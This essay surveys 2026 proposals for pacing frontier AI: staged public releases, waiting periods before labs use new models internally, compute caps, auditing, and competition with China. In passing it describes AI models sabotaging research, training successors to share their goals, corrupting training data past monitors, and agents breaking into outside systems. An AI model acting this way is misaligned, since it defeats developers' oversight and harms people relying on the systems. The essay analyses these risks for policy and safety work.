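The benefit comes mainly from having time to react. Suppose a failure happens once in 10 million sessions, and the regulator needs three reports to notice a pattern and then a week to act. At full release, about 73 failures would happen before the regulator acted, three before it noticed the pattern and 70 during the week that followed. In the 1% stage, there would be about four.

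This works only if people report failures. If they report one in ten, 30 million sessions would produce three failures on average but only a 26% chance of at least one report. Developers would therefore have to search their own records for failures, while protecting users' privacy, instead of waiting for complaints. The early users should also be a random sample of ordinary customers, unlike the approved organisations that tried GPT-5.6 first.

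Such a schedule would be good at catching failures that affect users independently and that someone can recognise soon afterwards, such as dangerous medical advice, an AI agent that deletes a customer's files, or a chatbot that becomes threatening in long conversations. It would catch slower harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, only if researchers followed the early users for months. Like the small release in Gans's model, it could miss harms that arise only when nearly everyone uses the product.

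A staged release would be a weak defence against deliberate misuse. An attacker who opened 300 accounts would have a 95% chance of getting at least one into a randomly chosen 1% of users, and could also wait for the full release. Developers would need to keep the most dangerous abilities behind separate checks at every stage. The schedule also would not prevent an accident during the developer's own testing, like the break-in at Hugging Face. A single catastrophe would still be unacceptable if it happened in the 1% stage.

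A staged release also depends on the developer being able to stop it. The developer of an open-weight model could offer it online first and publish the weights only after the last stage, which would reveal many ordinary failures while the developer could still correct them. But the developer would learn little from the online version about what people could do with the weights after removing the safeguards, so it would have to test the model with the safeguards removed before publishing the weights.

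## What would a waiting period before a lab uses its own new model achieve?

A developer that delays a model's public release can still have the model write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next one. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* uses a chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to compare the models most Anthropic employees could use with those the public could use. From late February to late September 2026, the internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on a capability index. The average rises to 5.4 if it includes the weeks when Fable 5 was offline.

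An internal waiting period, or deployment lag, delays a developer's use of its own new model to build later models. Its supporters worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build still better ones. If each generation speeds up work on the next, people may not have time to find and fix what goes wrong. A model could also sabotage the research it was helping with, or train its successor to share its own goals. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggested that companies should do AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. That would slow progress and postpone the first use in research of a model capable of such sabotage.

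### The proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower development so that work on preventing harm could keep up. His follow-up essay in November proposed a specific rule, which Lifland (2026) quotes in full in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later make the period much longer.

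Amodei presents the rule as a way to draw a line in a continuous range of activities. At one end, AI companies have used models for years to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model would build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks that models can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let them.

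The same essay proposes giving the government the power to block internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Without that power, a 60-day wait would end on schedule even if testers had found something alarming, and the company would decide how to respond.

Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait that begins when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, the company does not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but can still use it for safety research and other work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate and supposes that only six more generations of Claude models may separate us from the critical level of capability. Six waits would total 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because research continues with the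 previous model during each wait.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) proposes a more detailed design. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Under Wang's rule, the developer sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it may want to use. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact parameters, so the auditor can later confirm which model the developer is using without holding a copy. The waiting period begins when the developer submits the hash. Until it ends, the developer may only test the checkpoint for safety or continue training it.

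Suppose the wait is 30 days, and a developer files one checkpoint on 1 March and a better one on 15 March. Its researchers can start using the first on 31 March and the second on 14 April, and training doesn't have to stop. Wang considered also blocking the training of the next checkpoint, but that would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Researchers would also keep finding better methods while training was stopped, so progress could jump when it resumed.

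Wang would start with 10 days and perhaps increase the wait to 90, because some problems take longer to appear in more capable models. These include problems that arise when many copies work together, a task lasts a long time or a model remembers earlier work. In an emergency, such as a model already doing damage, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early for that incident only.

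Either version needs a definition of a new model. If a rule covered only models at least 20% better than the one before, a developer could introduce four in a row that were each 5% better, for a total improvement of about 22%, without waiting. Wang avoids this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

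### Why a repeated wait adds up

A three-month wait sets a lab back three months if it applies once, but longer if it applies to every new model, because each generation starts from a predecessor that was itself late.

A toy equation shows the effect. Let C be the capability of the best model, and suppose researchers improve it at a rate proportional to the capability of the model that helps them. If they can use the newest model immediately, C grows exponentially at some rate a. If they have to use a model of age L, then

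dC/dt = aC(t − L)

To find the new growth rate r, we try C = e^(rt). The left side becomes r·e^(rt) and the right side a·e^(r(t − L)). Dividing both by e^(rt) gives

r = a·e^(−rL)

If the growth rate without a wait is a = 2 per year, a wait of L = 3 months lowers the growth rate r to about 1.4 per year. Researchers always work with a model about 70% as capable as the newest one, so progress runs at about 70% of its former rate. A tenfold gain takes ln(10)/r years, which is 19.6 months instead of 13.8, so the three-month wait delays it by nearly six months.

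| Wait | Growth rate a year | Time for a tenfold gain | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 13.8 months | None |
| 14 days | 1.86 | 14.8 months | 1 month |
| 60 days | 1.55 | 17.8 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 1.41 | 19.6 months | 5.8 months |
| 9 months | 0.97 | 28.5 months | 14.7 months |

A short wait delays each tenfold gain in capability by about 2.3 times the length of the wait, whatever the value of a (2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10). The total delay therefore depends on how much further capability has to rise, and for a hundredfold gain it would be about 4.6 times the length of the wait.

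Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The equation supports this comparison too, because the wait has little effect on slow progress but slows a runaway process much more. If a were 10 a year instead of 2, the same three-month wait would cut the growth rate to 3.8 a year, or 38% of what it would have been.

However, the equation treats the newest model as the only source of progress. People's ideas and additional computing power also contribute, and a waiting period removes neither. The equation therefore probably overstates the effect of a wait today, when models still depend on human researchers for part of the work.

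### What the forecasts say

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a much more detailed simulation of how AI could speed up its own development. Lifland, who works there, used it to estimate how Amodei's proposals would affect the dates when AI could fully automate AI research and when it could do nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same simulation to estimate the effect on the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at almost everything.

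| Wait before internal use | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

The two sets of estimates agree well, but both depend on the same simulation, so they aren't independent. Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. Lifland calls this assumption generous, since Amodei's wording covers only models that are significantly more capable. The results are also medians of wide distributions, so the true delay could be much shorter or longer.

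Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is so short because research continues with the best model that has already completed its wait, and that model is only slightly behind the newest one. If researchers received new models every 84 days, the interval between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, a 14-day wait would leave them one version behind for a sixth of the time.

Amodei's September essay suggested that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed wait would not add that much time. Lifland likes the idea of a wait but wants a longer one, and thinks Anthropic's 14-day experiment is useful partly as practice.

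Anthropic's other delay moves the forecast dates even less. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. In Lifland's simulation, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company's other research continues in the meantime, so pretraining can use whatever the researchers have learned by January.

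Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may matter a lot to a company trying to stay ahead of a rival, even if the delay barely changes when the world reaches dangerous capabilities.

The better case for the pretraining delay is that Anthropic plans to use it to strengthen security around the model's parameters and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei could extend the delay if progress isn't satisfactory by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). But outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic has given up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one group of models and moved its computers to the next stage of training,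 as it would have done anyway.

### Should the public have the model during the wait?

Fourteen days is too short to find rare failures. Even if 1,000 testers completed 280,000 sessions without a serious failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 93,000. If a company then gave each of 10,000 copies of the model ten research tasks a day, they would do 100,000 tasks on the first day, enough to expect about one serious failure at that rate.

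The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports Amodei's waiting period but wants the public to supply the missing exposure. He would bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. At 100 million sessions a day, that would be 9 billion sessions. Brinton had proposed a similar rule a week earlier, under which companies could use only publicly released models for their internal research, but with no 90-day minimum.

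Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow if nobody requires companies to close it. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, work with cloud providers and lawyers, and train the model for tasks its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. That takes effort away from the race to superintelligence, which could eventually be worth far more than selling the current model. Companies may also fear a political reaction if each release threatens more jobs. And as progress speeds up, the same gap in months will mean a larger difference in ability. Patel thinks regular releases would give the public and governments warning of what is coming and make it harder for one company to gain power in secret.

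Patel's most important argument is that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, Patel doubts they could catch a group of AI agents corrupting the training data for future models.

This argument is stronger for dangers that come from the model itself. If a company fears that the model has goals of its own, giving it access to the company's research systems is at least as risky as letting strangers chat with it. But much of the danger from public release comes from users, and a model that would help a determined criminal may be reasonably safe among employees who aren't trying to misuse it. So a company could have good reasons to use a model internally before its safeguards against outsiders are ready.

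Public use would also give limited evidence about the danger that a waiting period is supposed to address. Most customers don't ask a model to design another model, and Patel suggests that public versions might refuse to do advanced AI research, to keep foreign rivals from using them for it. Nine billion harmless sessions about homework, spreadsheets and ordinary software would provide little evidence about whether the model would sabotage an experiment in its developer's data centre. Engine shutdowns near land were good evidence for ocean flights because the engine was doing the same job in both places, but a model's work for the public differs from its work inside the lab.

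The public could still find some general faults, such as dishonesty, that matter in both settings, and these would be easier to study if many outside researchers had access to the model. But the amendment would also change developers' incentives. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic's current pause on general releases would prevent it from using a new model to build the next one. The company would therefore have a strong reason to finish its misuse filters, and an equally strong reason to declare them finished too early. Patel says companies should take the time to build proper safeguards before release, but the rule would make an outside test of those safeguards even more necessary.

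### More safety research instead of slower progress

A waiting period gives safety researchers more time but no more computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether society would do better to give them more computing power, and who should give it up.

In Gan's model, an AI company running at full speed spends 50% of its computing power on making models more capable, 5% on making them safer and 45% on serving customers. At that speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms the top human experts. The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI during this period.

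In the model, some of the danger builds up with every month that a powerful system is in use, and the rest comes from each step up in capability, however quickly the company takes it. Slower research spreads the same steps over more months. This gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one, but also prolongs exposure to the AI systems that already exist. Safety research reduces both kinds of danger from then on, so doing it early protects people for longer.

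Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the company moves computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, the chance falls to 51%. The company still reaches each level of capability on the original date, but customers lose the equivalent of about two months of normal service over the 18 months. Among the policies Gan tested that could also slow capability research, the best lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

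If the initial chance of catastrophe is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%. That is a larger proportional fall than when the initial chance is 75%, but extra safety research removes nearly half of the underlying danger in both cases. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the danger added up over the whole period. H falls from 1.39 to 0.71 when the initial chance is 75%, and from 0.29 to 0.15 when it is 25%.

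These results are an argument against relying on a wait alone. If Gan is right, a company that waited 60 days without increasing its safety work could miss most of the available benefit. But a 51% chance of catastrophe is still terrible. Gan also describes the figures as consequences of assumed risks, not estimates of the real ones.

The conclusion also depends on how much computing power the company already uses to serve customers. The more it uses for capability research, the less progress slows when it takes a little away. In Gan's calculations, once capability research uses more than about 64% of the total, the company loses less by taking computing power for safety from that research than from customers, even if customers could use everything the research frees at the end. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one leading company, in which at least 73% of computing costs went to things other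 than serving paying customers. On those figures, the company should take the extra computing power from capability research, which would slow its progress.

Time matters more if safety knowledge can grow without much computing power. Some research may require people to think through a problem or watch a model's behaviour over many months. Gan finds that slowing capability research becomes more attractive in that case, because extra computers add less to what researchers would learn anyway. In Gan's model, a waiting period could therefore help, but mainly where safety researchers lack time rather than computers.

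### Caps on research computing

A government could also slow capability research directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power a company may spend on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by a year. That is about three times the delay Gould and Bostock estimated for a 60-day wait, though the milestones differ somewhat. Larsen and Dean don't think a year would be enough to make advanced AI safe, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place.

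The cap would leave companies with spare computing power for customers and safety research, so it could be combined with the kind of spending Gan recommends. It would also work immediately, whereas a waiting period does little while AI adds only modestly to research and has more effect as researchers depend more on their newest models.

Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge a cap on AI R&D compute to be about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. Ignoring politics, they would use both, the cap to slow progress now and the waiting period for its longer-term benefits. They consider the choice close enough that supporters should push for whichever is clearly easier to achieve. Using both seems reasonable, because a cap limits how much compute a company can use for research, while a waiting period limits how soon it can use a new model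 for that research.

Neither measure requires a regulator to decide how dangerous a particular model is. Amodei wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models. Lifland accepts that they should have it in addition to these measures, but expects constant disputes over how to use it because the science of measuring these risks is still poor. A fixed wait is cruder, but a company can't avoid it by presenting an optimistic risk assessment.

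### Checking that a company is waiting

An internal wait is much harder to verify than a wait before release, because the public can see when a company releases a model but not when its employees use an unreleased one.

Wang's hashes would show when the waiting period started and whether the model had changed since, but an auditor would need the company's internal records to see what employees did with it. Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how such records could work in the full web version of the compute-cap proposal. The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, how much computing power it used and, where relevant, which model was involved. Staff and AI systems would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of some randomly chosen projects, and an outside auditor would check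 them.

Dean and Larsen point out that the same system could verify a waiting period. The auditor would search the log for capability research involving a model still in its waiting period. They don't think basic logging would be reliable enough if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but they estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

A small error in reported computing use matters less for a cap on capability research than for a waiting period. If a company reports that 15% of its computing power goes to capability research and the real share is 16%, it has still slowed down considerably. But a model in its waiting period might need only a small amount of computing power to suggest a better training method.

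Deciding which jobs count as capability research is also difficult. Dean and Larsen would include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers research *aimed at* improving capabilities. An employee who uses the new model to study why it makes mistakes could honestly call the work safety research and still learn how to build a better model. A loose definition would therefore let much of the capability research continue, but a strict one would delay some useful safety work.

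Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. They could check whether the company keeps to its 14-day wait by talking to researchers as well as reading records. Other companies would probably want similar checks on each other before agreeing to a longer wait.

### Would the United States lose ground to China?

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who could use each new model as soon as they had trained it. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China didn't slow down at all, the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait would use up roughly a third to two-thirds of that lead. The nine-month wait that Lifland and colleagues suggested could use up all of it.

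If American progress slowed, China's would probably slow somewhat too, because Chinese companies would have less to copy. Lifland and colleagues note that these companies learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Chinese companies could also steal American models or research.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), from the research group Forethought, argues that America's main advantage over China is computing power, not a lead of a few months. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this could make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The speed advantage is smaller than the computing advantage because researchers can't do everything in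 parallel.

By this reasoning the United States could slow down and still keep pace. Suppose the Chinese company has 1 unit of computing power and uses half of it for capability research. The American company has 3.5 units, so under a 15% cap on capability research it could use 0.525 units, about the same amount. It would have nearly 3 units left for customers, safety and security, compared with half a unit at the Chinese company.

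A waiting period makes a company's researchers use older models. If an American company is six months ahead of China and has to wait three, its researchers still use models about three months ahead of China's best. They lose that advantage only if the wait is longer than the lead. Countries with a small lead therefore have a reason to prefer short waits. The best open-weight models lag the best closed ones by a few months, which leaves less room for a wait than Amodei's figure does.

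Parrack adds that China could erase much of an unsecured lead overnight by stealing a model's parameters. If companies used a slower pace to improve their security, they might protect more of their lead than they lost by slowing down. Racing can also cause delays. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, after its agents broke into outside systems.

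Much of Parrack's case depends on America keeping its advantage in computing power. Parrack considers two developments that would make a long slowdown riskier: China pooling its chips in one project while American companies remain divided, and American controls on chip exports failing. Amodei also wants tighter chip controls and, according to Mowshowitz, argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

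Lifland doubts that a purely American slowdown could be long enough, because the necessary safety research is expected to take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming slowly only if China refused. Amodei writes as if good choices at home could make the risk very small, and considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days is compatible with both positions, but Lifland sees it as a small step towards a much longer slowdown, while Amodei sees it as one of several measures that would let companies keep building.
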